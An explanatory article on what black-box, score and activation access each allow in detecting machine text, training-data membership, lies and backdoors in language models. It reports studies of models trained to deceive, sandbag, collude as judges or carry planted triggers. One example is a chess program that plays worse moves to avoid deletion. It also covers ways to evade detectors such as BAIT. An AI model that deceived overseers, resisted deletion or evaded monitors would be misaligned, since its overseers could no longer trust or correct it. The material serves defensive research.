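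Glimpse, which rebuilds a full distribution from the few top probabilities an interface returns, scores 0.930 in the same comparison. That is only slightly better than DALD, which uses no scores from the source model. Wong and colleagues add that Glimpse's default version relied on top probabilities from GPT-4 that OpenAI's interface no longer provides. A detector that needs a provider's scores can thus stop working when the provider changes its interface, while one that runs on a local surrogate keeps working, though perhaps less well on newer models.

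Researchers disagree about how closely the surrogate has to match the source model. Wong and colleagues hold that detection stays strong only when the match is close. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) argues that a detector needs only a competent language model, because the signal is how predictable the text is. Its detector uses Qwen2 0.5B, a very small open model, to score text from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models. Its AUROC was only 3 to 7 points lower (out of 100) on text from closed models than on text from open ones.

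That gap doesn't measure how much using a surrogate worsens detection, because the small Qwen model also scored the text from the open models. The results still show that text from leading closed models remains detectable without those models' scores. Detector performance depends heavily on the test. On the benchmark in *Beyond Global Scalars*, an earlier detector averaged only 77.1 points, far below the near-perfect figures from other studies.

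Editing remains a problem at any level of access. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) cites evidence that paraphrasing can greatly weaken several detection schemes without changing the content. Zeng and colleagues had T5-3B replace up to half of the tokens in GPT-4's biomedical answers, and DALD still did better on these than the untuned detectors did on the originals. But random replacement is a milder test than rewriting a text to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues report that detectors of this type often have high false-positive rates even without editing.

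### Membership and the least likely tokens

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, and membership inference relies on this effect. The simplest test, the loss attack, flags a text as training data if its average log-probability is high. As with detecting machine-written text, this average doesn't separate memorization from predictability, because a model assigns high probability to a dull sentence whether or not it was trained on it.

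Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at a text's least likely tokens. It assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that training on the text would have made them less surprising. The score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where the sum runs over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is their number. A higher score, closer to zero, suggests that the text was in the training data. K is often 20.

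A ten-token text might have eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. The logarithms of the last two are −6.91 and −9.21, so the 20% score, which is their average, is about −8.06. The average over all ten tokens is −2.17. If training had raised the probability of both rare tokens to 0.01, the 20% score would be 3.45 higher, at −4.61, while the average over all ten would be only 0.69 higher, at −1.48.

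These rare tokens are the hardest to measure from labels. With 1,000 samples at the right position, no estimate of the 20% score comes close to the true value of −8.06. A user will miss the rarer token about 90% of the time. If a program then replaces its estimated probability of zero with a floor of 10⁻⁸, the score becomes −12.7, even if the estimate for the other token is exact. If the rarer token turns up once, its estimated probability is 0.001 and the score becomes −6.9.

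### Recovering the scores through an interface

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, avoided sampling by using the same kind of binary search on token biases as Carlini and colleagues. They checked whether a bias was large enough by looking at OpenAI's list of top log-probabilities rather than the top token alone. This let them run their membership test, PAC, on models that returned at most five scores at a time.

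PAC takes the average log-probability of the most likely 5% of a text's tokens and subtracts the average for the least likely 30%. It repeats the calculation for five copies of the text with randomly swapped pairs of tokens. A large difference between the original's score and the copies' scores counts as evidence that the model memorised the original. The swapped copies play the same role as DetectGPT's altered copies.

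Ye and colleagues compared PAC with six other tests on two benchmarks. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, PAC's average AUROC was 0.657, compared with 0.629 for the runner-up, Min-K%. On StackMIA, their own collection of posts from question-and-answer sites, the averages were 0.621 and 0.593. They describe the gains as 4.5% and 5.9%, but each is a difference of 0.028 in AUROC, and both PAC and Min-K% remain closer to guessing than to perfect separation.

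They nevertheless used PAC to estimate how many questions from public tests had been in OpenAI's training data. PAC flagged 95% of 1,319 school mathematics problems as training data for davinci-002, an older model, and 64% of 50 such problems for GPT-4. These shares are hard to interpret because PAC is often wrong. With a threshold fitted to part of each benchmark, it was right 65% of the time on WikiMIA and 58% on StackMIA. The number of false alarms among the flagged problems is unknown without a set of similar problems that the models had certainly never seen.

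PAC also requires many queries. If each token takes about 15, as in the earlier binary search, a 64-token text and its five shuffled copies take 5,760. PAC needs both a bias setting and some visible scores, so OpenAI's 2024 change to the bias setting would block this version of the search, though not one that reads only the top token.

### Estimating membership from continuations

WPMIA (Niu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a word's probability by sampling words from the model, without using scores or a bias. A sampled word that exactly matches the real one counts as 1. A second model rates how similar other sampled words are to the real one, and a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.37, while a similarity of 0 counts as about 0.007. The estimate therefore hardly ever falls to zero, even when the samples miss a rare word. But a word with a true probability of 0.0001 will get an estimate of about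 0.007 or more, so WPMIA measures how close the model's guesses are in meaning to the real word, as well as how probable that word is.

WPMIA averages the logarithms of these estimates over the whole text, and does so three times: for the text alone (L₀), after a series of passages that were not in the training data (L_N), and after a series that were (L_M). The score is

S = (L_N − L_M) / L₀

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −3.0 alone, −3.6 after the unseen passages and −2.7 after the seen ones. Its score is (−3.6 − (−2.7)) / −3.0, or 0.3. A text with corresponding values of −3.0, −3.1 and −2.9 scores about 0.07. The higher score is evidence of membership in the training data, because unseen passages tend to lower the probability of training texts more than that of other texts.

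The table compares WPMIA's AUROC with that of three methods that read the target model's logits. ReCaLL is the most similar to WPMIA, since it also measures how a text's likelihood changes when unseen passages precede it.

| Benchmark and models | WPMIA | Loss | Min-K% | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens, four open models | 0.848 | 0.650 | 0.672 | 0.852 |
| WikiMIA, 64 tokens, four open models | 0.845 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.857 |
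| WikiMIA, 128 tokens, four open models | 0.817 | 0.671 | 0.716 | 0.844 |
| MIMIR, Pythia 6.9B, seven subjects | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.737 | 0.732 |
| WikiMIA-25, Pythia 6.9B | 0.890 | 0.730 | 0.773 | 0.961 |
| WikiMIA-25, Qwen3 8B | 0.659 | 0.591 | 0.568 | 0.910 |

On WikiMIA, a method that reads only text beats Min-K% by 0.10 to 0.19. This does not necessarily mean that auditors no longer need scores.

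### Whether labels are now enough

WPMIA has less access to the target than Min-K% but also uses example passages, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of access. Without the passages, WPMIA scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on WikiMIA with Pythia 6.9B, and the loss attack, which averages exact log-probabilities, scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher. When both methods use passages, ReCaLL with logits scores higher than WPMIA in every row of the table. The difference is small on WikiMIA and MIMIR but reaches 0.25 on Qwen3 8B, the newest open model in the tests, though WPMIA used only ten samples per word there. The passages explain most of WPMIA's success, but access to logits or log-probabilities still improves detection.

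An auditor must also find suitable passages. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven seen passages with three of the seven unseen ones, WPMIA's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.49, no better than guessing. With correctly labelled passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, the AUROC on Wikipedia texts was 0.57. With passages that language models had generated for the purpose, it was 0.75. This last figure is more relevant to an outsider who doesn't know what was in the training data.

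#### Dates and style

WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. StackMIA has a similar gap, between posts from before 2017 and posts from 2023 onwards. A model trained in 2022 will assign low probability to a sentence about a 2023 event even if it has memorised no articles. Some of the separation between members and non-members may therefore come from the subject matter. WPMIA's example passages could strengthen this effect, because seven passages about recent events change the model's predictions for the text that follows.

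Researchers could test this by applying the same score to a model trained on neither group, or by training a simple classifier to tell the groups apart from their wording alone. If either control also separated the groups, the benchmark would be measuring something other than memory. Niu and colleagues report no such control.

MIMIR avoids the date gap by taking members and non-members from the training and test parts of the same collection, the Pile. But it filters out test texts that overlap too much with the training part, and the remaining texts may be more unusual than the members. The results give some reason to suspect this. On mathematics problems, the loss attack scored 0.946 against a model with 160 million parameters and 0.929 against one with 6.9 billion, although larger models usually memorise more. On ordinary web pages, where members and non-members may be more alike, neither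 the loss attack nor WPMIA exceeded 0.57 at any model size.

For commercial models, the membership labels are uncertain. Koike and colleagues restricted their membership tests to open models because nobody outside the companies knows what closed models were trained on. Niu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.663 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without access to the training data, readers can't tell whether GPT-5-Chat memorised more of the passages or responded more strongly to other differences between the two groups. Niu and colleagues also had to instruct these chat models to return only the next word, and their answers may differ from what the underlying networks would predict.

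#### False alarms

At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, WPMIA identified an average of 42% of the presumed members across the three commercial models, ranging from 22% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67% for GPT-5-Chat. The benchmark had 120 non-members, seven of which served as example passages, so a 5% limit allows about five false alarms. One or two unusual texts could therefore shift the threshold noticeably.

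A 5% false-positive rate is high for a claim that a particular document was in the training data. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. WPMIA would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 495, so only about 8% of the flagged documents would have been in the training data. The test is more informative for someone who already has good reason to suspect a document, or who compares the average scores of two large groups of documents that differ only in whether the developer could have trained on them.

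#### Queries per verdict

With ten samples per word, WPMIA took about 1,000 requests to judge one short passage. This cost a little over $1 for GPT-5-Chat, about $1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about a third of a dollar for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with 32 requests running at once, each passage took one and a half to four minutes. A user with the target model's scores for the whole text could compute Min-K% from a single pass.

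Ten samples per word is also too few for the best results. On WikiMIA's 32-token passages, with Pythia 6.9B as the target, WPMIA's AUROC rose from 0.68 with ten samples to 0.84 with 100. At the same prices, 100 samples per word would cost about $11 per passage for GPT-5-Chat, and a 300-page novel contains a few thousand passages of that length.

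## Detection by questioning the model: lies, backdoors and fine-tuning

A detector of machine-written text has to score whatever text it is given, including the rarest tokens. Someone checking whether a model has just lied, or whether it has a backdoor, can instead choose what to ask. Yes-or-no questions largely avoid rare tokens, so the answers alone may be enough, though scores make each answer more informative.

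*I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, whose author also co-wrote a 2023 paper on lie detection, gives an example in which a researcher asks a model whether its previous statement was accurate. In this example, a model that has just lied answers "yes" 73% of the time, and an honest model does so 95% of the time. The lying model is therefore 5.4 times as likely as the honest one to answer "no", but the honest model is only 1.3 times as likely to answer "yes". If lies and honest statements are equally common, one answer gives on average about 0.07 bits of information about whether the statement was a lie, so a detector needs many such questions.

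### Forty-eight questions after a suspected lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that uses 48 fixed questions. The paper counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt, which excludes honest mistakes.

After the suspected lie, they append one question and record whether the model's most likely answer is "yes" or "no". They then return the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. Twenty-four of the questions concern lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 have no clear right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between "yes" and "no". They ask the same questions whatever the suspected lie was about.

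The answers, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", go into a logistic regression:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_48 x_48)))

Here x_i is the answer to question i, and the weight w_i is positive if a "yes" suggests a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the weights and the constant b on 70% of a set of 2,560 statements by GPT-3.5, half of which were lies it had been instructed to tell.

This version reads only the model's answers, so label-only access is enough. With the weights unchanged, its AUROC was above 0.99 on unfamiliar topics and 0.98 when the model lied about only one topic. It was 0.76 for role-plays in which a lie served a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. It ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, but from 0.46 to 1.00 on five versions of LLaMA-7B.

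The detector seems to measure whether a model is likely to go on lying, not only whether it has lied. Its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied in later replies. It can therefore flag a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet. It can also miss a lie if the prompt tells the model to answer truthfully from then on.

### What answer probabilities add

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried replacing each 1 or 0 with the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 after an honest statement and 0.6 after a lie. The most likely answer is "yes" both times, but the difference between the log-probabilities falls from 2.2 to 0.4.

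The table gives the AUROC of detectors that used only one group of questions.

| Kind of lie | Questions about lying, answers only | Questions about lying, scores | Ambiguous questions, answers only | Ambiguous questions, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, on instruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| On one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| To reach a goal | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
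| To agree with a user's wrong answer | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Other models, on instruction | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Answers alone were enough to detect lies like those in the training data. Scores helped most with lies on one topic only, raising the AUROC of the ambiguous questions from 0.55 to 0.99. They also helped in three of the four comparisons in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. With all 48 questions, scores raised the AUROC for detecting agreement with a user's wrong answer from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.74. Answers did slightly better than scores in three of the table's twelve comparisons.

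Using scores doesn't increase the number of queries, but the interface has to return the log-probabilities of both "yes" and "no", and those of several leading commercial models no longer do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest estimating the log-probabilities by repeated sampling but did not test this. With 100 samples per question, a user would need 4,800 queries for each suspected lie instead of 48. When "yes" has a probability of 0.9, the error in the estimated difference between the two log-probabilities would be about 0.3, which is small enough to detect a fall in that difference from 2.2 to 0.4.

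### Lies that come from training

These results did not hold up well in later tests. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) covers lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies they learned in training. In many of its settings, both the question-based detector and detectors that read activations did little better than guessing.

When a lie detector fails, it can be hard to tell whether the detector or the test is at fault. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may come to believe the claim or may repeat it as a reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models trained to conceal something and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

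The three researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some, for example, reason as if the user is a woman but deny holding this belief when asked. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics when the question is in English. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies where the hidden belief was clear in the reasoning.

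They compared the log-probability version of the question-based detector, using 50 questions, with two probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The Apollo probe averages its score over the whole reply. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

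| Detector | Access | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Scores | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies about three times out of four, but at this threshold it separated them barely better than chance.

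A fourth detector, which reads only text, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. It uses another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to judge the whole transcript, including the reasoning. But the result is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The judge also needs the raw reasoning, which OpenAI, for example, withholds from customers. An auditor who can't see the reasoning would have to rely on methods like those in the table, where access to activations gave better results than access to scores, though still not good ones.

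Cooney and colleagues also used prompts to give the hidden belief about the user's gender to models that had not been fine-tuned. The question-based detector and the Apollo probe stayed near chance on balanced accuracy, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no current detector can support a claim such as "this model does not have this goal" with 95% confidence. They think a lie detector could plausibly serve a weaker purpose, as one of several auditing tools.

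### Asking whether the model lied

When Pacchiardi and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied, it never admitted a lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that larger models respond better to this question. The study tested models in 12 kinds of situation that encourage lying. In one, a chess program learns that its developers will delete it if its rating gets too high, and then chooses a worse move. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B recognised its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance.

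Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character when addressed directly. The third-person version asks for a rating from 1 to 100 as ordinary text, so it doesn't need logits. Any model that can read the transcript can give the rating, so the method doesn't have to query the target.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question correctly, which takes far more access than black-box methods have. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above prompting alone, and larger models with only a prompt often did better. A detector trained on one case of pretended inability worked well on the chess program, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate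 underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned what each situation looks like instead of what lies have in common.

The labels in this study are uncertain. About 25% of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, and 46% changed for one kind of flattery. A model that changes its answer under pressure may simply have been unsure.

### A contest with two tracks

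In July 2026, the research group Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to large models, held a lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, and black-box and white-box methods had separate rankings. The research organisation EleutherAI, which led both rankings for most of the month, published an account of the contest.

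In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the target freely and use a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The white-box track added the target's activations and output probabilities. Treating the target's probabilities as white-box access is contrary to the logit-or-label rule. A detector could read the judge's probabilities in either track.

The targets were Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The table gives average AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

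| Method | Track | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Organisers' best probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. These are validation scores, and the final ranking depends on a hidden test set. White-box access raised both teams' scores by only about 0.02, while better use of the judge raised the black-box score by 0.17 over the organisers' version.

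EleutherAI's black-box method runs the judge four times per transcript. In the first run, the judge answers the user's question itself, without being given the target's final reply. In the second, it rewrites the reply as a list of plain factual claims. In the last two, it classifies the reply as honest or deceptive, with the options in opposite orders to cancel any bias toward the first. The contest allowed 30 minutes for 400 transcripts, so a detector had about 4.5 seconds for each.

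For the white-box track, EleutherAI also showed the target its own reply as if another model had written it, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". This comparison had the same weight as the judge's verdict. An activation probe contributed only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. The entry's white-box access was therefore mostly access to token probabilities rather than activations.

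#### What the judge was detecting

The judge could do well partly because most lies in the contest were false statements about the world. To find out how much a judge relies on its own knowledge, EleutherAI picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and claimed not to know. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others, but nothing in the text shows which.

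Three judge models still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could itself answer the question was a better predictor of the correct label, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can guess which facts another model has learned. This is useful for trivia but would not help with information only the target has, such as a goal it acquired in training.

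EleutherAI also questions the contest's definition of a lie. That definition comes from *Liars' Bench* and requires only that a model state something it believes to be false. One reply in the benchmark explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places the city in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie even though it also tells the reader where Ankara is.

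### The case for reading activations

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues that detectors should read the target's internals. Its first argument is that a judge model powerful enough to check a strong model may not be trustworthy. For example, the team trained a model that rates the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it approves every transcript in which it helped with biological weapons itself. A weaker judge may be trustworthy but easy to fool. Another of the team's models writes code that works only for the test case it is given and persuades a small judge to accept it, even after the judge was warned about this trick.

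The team also argues that a model's outputs may contain no evidence of a secret goal. Its example is a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions but denies having such a goal. The example only partly supports the argument, because an auditor could find the habit by asking about physics and counting words. Cases in which auditors failed are stronger evidence. In an exercise organised by Anthropic, the team with only black-box access did not find the misbehaviour that the organisers had trained into a model. In one of FAR.AI's own studies, testers with black-box access could not tell which models were underperforming on purpose.

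Probes avoid both problems in principle. A model probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations to keep a deception consistent, and a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) has no goals that would lead it to collude. FAR.AI's team concedes that a probe can pick up the wrong feature and may generalise less well than a judge with broad world knowledge.

The contest is a reason to take that concession seriously. EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wide range of deception tests. Each probe did very well on some tests but scored lies lower than honest replies on at least one other. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the published code for the Apollo probe. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies, but after correction it caught 73.2%. Access to activations makes it possible to find beliefs that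 never appear in the text, but no probe in these studies did so reliably.

### Recovering a planted sentence

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, detects backdoors that make a model produce one fixed sentence, such as a command to delete a database. It searches for the planted sentence rather than the secret trigger, because an auditor who doesn't know what the trigger does can't tell when they have found it.

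Training on the planted sentence teaches the model that each of its words follows from the ones before. Because hardly any ordinary reply starts the same way, the model tends to complete the sentence once it has the first words, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability Q(t) of the sentence's t-th token after the earlier ones:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

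Here ε is the share of training examples with the backdoor, m is the sentence's length in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The model's average probability for the whole correct reply is α on examples with the backdoor and β on the others. The second term in the denominator is the chance that an ordinary reply would contain the same token at that point, which is tiny because it is divided by V. In one model, only 1% of the training examples carried the backdoor (ε = 0.01), but with α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is still at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

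An auditor therefore needs to guess only the first token. For a seven-token sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000 candidates to try instead of 32,000⁷. BAIT appends each candidate to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. If the probability is spread over many tokens, BAIT drops the candidate. If one token clearly leads, it adds that token and continues, for up to 20 tokens. If the result falls between these two cases, it tries each of the top five tokens and keeps the one with the most predictable continuation.

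This last step matters for sentences that begin with ordinary words. One planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have". BAIT reports a backdoor if the average probability over the recovered sentence is above 0.9.

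Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, of 122 open models, its average AUROC was 0.98, and the reported precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The two larger groups included 55 clean models, so one false alarm is a rate of about 2%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be several times higher. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models. Five methods that search for the trigger with gradients, and so need white-box access, had an average AUROC of about 0.6. Shen and colleagues had to adapt those methods to language models, but the comparison shows that better questions can improve detection more than deeper access does.

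#### Access and cost

BAIT reads the probabilities of possible next tokens, so it needs score access, which Shen and colleagues call black-box. It can work with a partial list of these probabilities. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning interface, which returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. BAIT flagged all three models and, for two of them, recovered the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce. Three clean models scored far below the detection threshold.

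Scanning an open model took about 13 minutes on average, but about 95 minutes for Gemma 2 27B, which has a much larger vocabulary. Testing 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts through an interface takes at least 640,000 queries. At the price Carlini and colleagues paid for very short queries, these queries would cost about $3, but longer prompts and fine-tuned models cost more.

Text alone might also be enough for much of this search, because BAIT looks for tokens with average probabilities close to 1. If a user sampled one token after each of the 20 prompts, a token with an average probability of 0.95 would appear about 19 times. Distinguishing closer probabilities, such as 0.26 and 0.17, would take many more samples. The interface would also have to let the user supply the start of the reply. This is an inference from the method's design, not an experimental result.

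An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the planted sentence through ordinary training replies. When 20% of the training examples carried the backdoor and another 20% contained these pieces, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. But the quality of ordinary replies fell by a third, and the model produced the planted sentence without the trigger about 9% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would have caught this model without flagging any of the clean models with published scores.

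### Catching a trigger in use

Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals instead of producing a fixed output, so the model carries out any harmful request that contains the trigger. BAIT doesn't suit these backdoors because it searches for one repeated sentence. BEAT, the method in *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses refusals as the signal. It checks each message a user sends, not the model as a whole.

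BEAT puts a harmful request that the model normally refuses in front of the user's message. This request, which Yi and colleagues call a probe, asks for a program to hack into a government database. If the message doesn't contain the trigger, the model still refuses, whether the message is harmless or harmful. If it does contain the trigger, the model often starts to comply with the probe.

To measure the change from text alone, BEAT samples several replies to the probe by itself and several to the probe with the message attached. It keeps only about the first ten words of each reply, since a refusal usually shows at the start. A separate language model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then computes the earth mover's distance between the two sets of lists, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. If the distance exceeds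 a threshold, BEAT treats the message as containing the trigger.

Across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, BEAT's average AUROC was above 0.996. It also detected prompts designed to break a model's safeguards without a backdoor, with an average above 0.96. These averages don't measure how many harmless messages BEAT would wrongly flag, which matters to a service that checks every message. Checking each message requires several extra short replies, though the service can reuse the replies to the probe alone.

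Label-only access was enough here because refusing and complying are different enough to tell apart from a few samples. But BEAT can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can protect a running service but can't show before release that a model has no backdoor. Yi and colleagues classify defences that read output probabilities as grey-box, which would include BAIT.

Other methods also choose their inputs to expose a backdoor. ICLScan introduces new triggers through examples in the prompt and tests whether the model learns to respond to them unusually easily, and a study from August 2026 feeds a model's outputs back to it as inputs. No such method can find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable by any queries.

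### Signs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give a model a belief that it denies when asked. An auditor may then learn more from a question that doesn't mention the belief. Cooney and colleagues asked a model that secretly believes the user is a woman to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. The French verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and the model used the feminine. It claimed to have no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

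On a set of such indirect questions, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. A similar model from *Liars' Bench* did so in 49%. In some of these cases the belief showed only in the reasoning, so a user who sees only the final text would notice fewer cases. The auditor also has to suspect the right belief and compare the answers with those of the original model, which may itself tend to assume one gender.

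It is less clear whether scores help to detect fine-tuning. In a November 2026 study, accuracy was 0.639 after the researchers dropped token probabilities, which matches 23 correct results in 36 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.78, which is too wide to show whether the probabilities made a difference.

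## What queries alone can prove in an audit

An audit is a structured test of whether a system meets some standard, such as a limit on harmful replies or on unequal treatment. If an auditor queries a model at length and finds nothing wrong, how much that result shows depends on the standard. Queries can determine with known confidence whether a model meets some standards, but no number of queries is enough for others.

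### What a clean record shows

If a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives, and an auditor draws n of them independently at random, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this is about e^(−3), or 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million queries without a failure.

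At a failure rate of 0.03%, a service with 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 of them and could still pass this test one time in 20.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An auditor who samples last month's customer requests learns about similar customers but nothing about attackers. The test inputs must be independent too. If the 10,000 queries are rewordings of 100 requests, all the versions of one request may pass or fail together. In the worst case, they count as only 100 independent queries, and the bound rises to about 3%.

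A faulty model can pass an audit because the auditor never tried the inputs on which it fails, or because it happened to give a good reply to an input on which it sometimes fails. Log-probabilities help only with the second problem. Suppose a model should answer "no" to every question in a test but has a probability of 0.00001 of answering "yes" to each. An auditor who samples one answer to each of 10,000 questions will see no failure about 90% of the time, while an auditor who can see log-probabilities can read the 0.00001 from the first reply. Now suppose the model always fails on one question in 100,000 and never on the rest. Both auditors have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, because neither is likely to ask a question that causes it.

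Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators log-probabilities and note that these make results vary less from run to run. An evaluator with little time can therefore reach a firm estimate from fewer samples.

### Guessing a secret trigger

A backdoor makes a model fail on inputs that testers are unlikely to try. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. The probability that a billion random guesses include the right one is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing a billion random texts of 500 tokens, each containing 496 five-token sequences, raises the probability to only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹².

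Real triggers can be much easier to find. An attacker may want a phrase that people can remember and type. If all five tokens come from 1,000 common words, a billion guesses have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. Some triggers are patterns, such as a grammatical structure or a writing style, so many different inputs activate them and ordinary testing is more likely to include such an input. The planted behaviour may also appear without the trigger, as it does in the models that BAIT scans.

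A model may also react to part of a trigger. If each correct token measurably raised the probability of the planted behaviour, an auditor who sees scores could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 250,000 queries. An auditor who sees only labels would notice nothing until the output changed. But a careful attacker can try to remove these partial reactions, and cryptographers have studied the limits of hiding what a program does.

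### Programs whose code reveals more than queries

An obfuscator is a tool that rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. A perfect one would turn the program into a "virtual black box", so that having its code (white-box access) would be no more useful than being able to run it (query access). *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, first appeared in 2001 and proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

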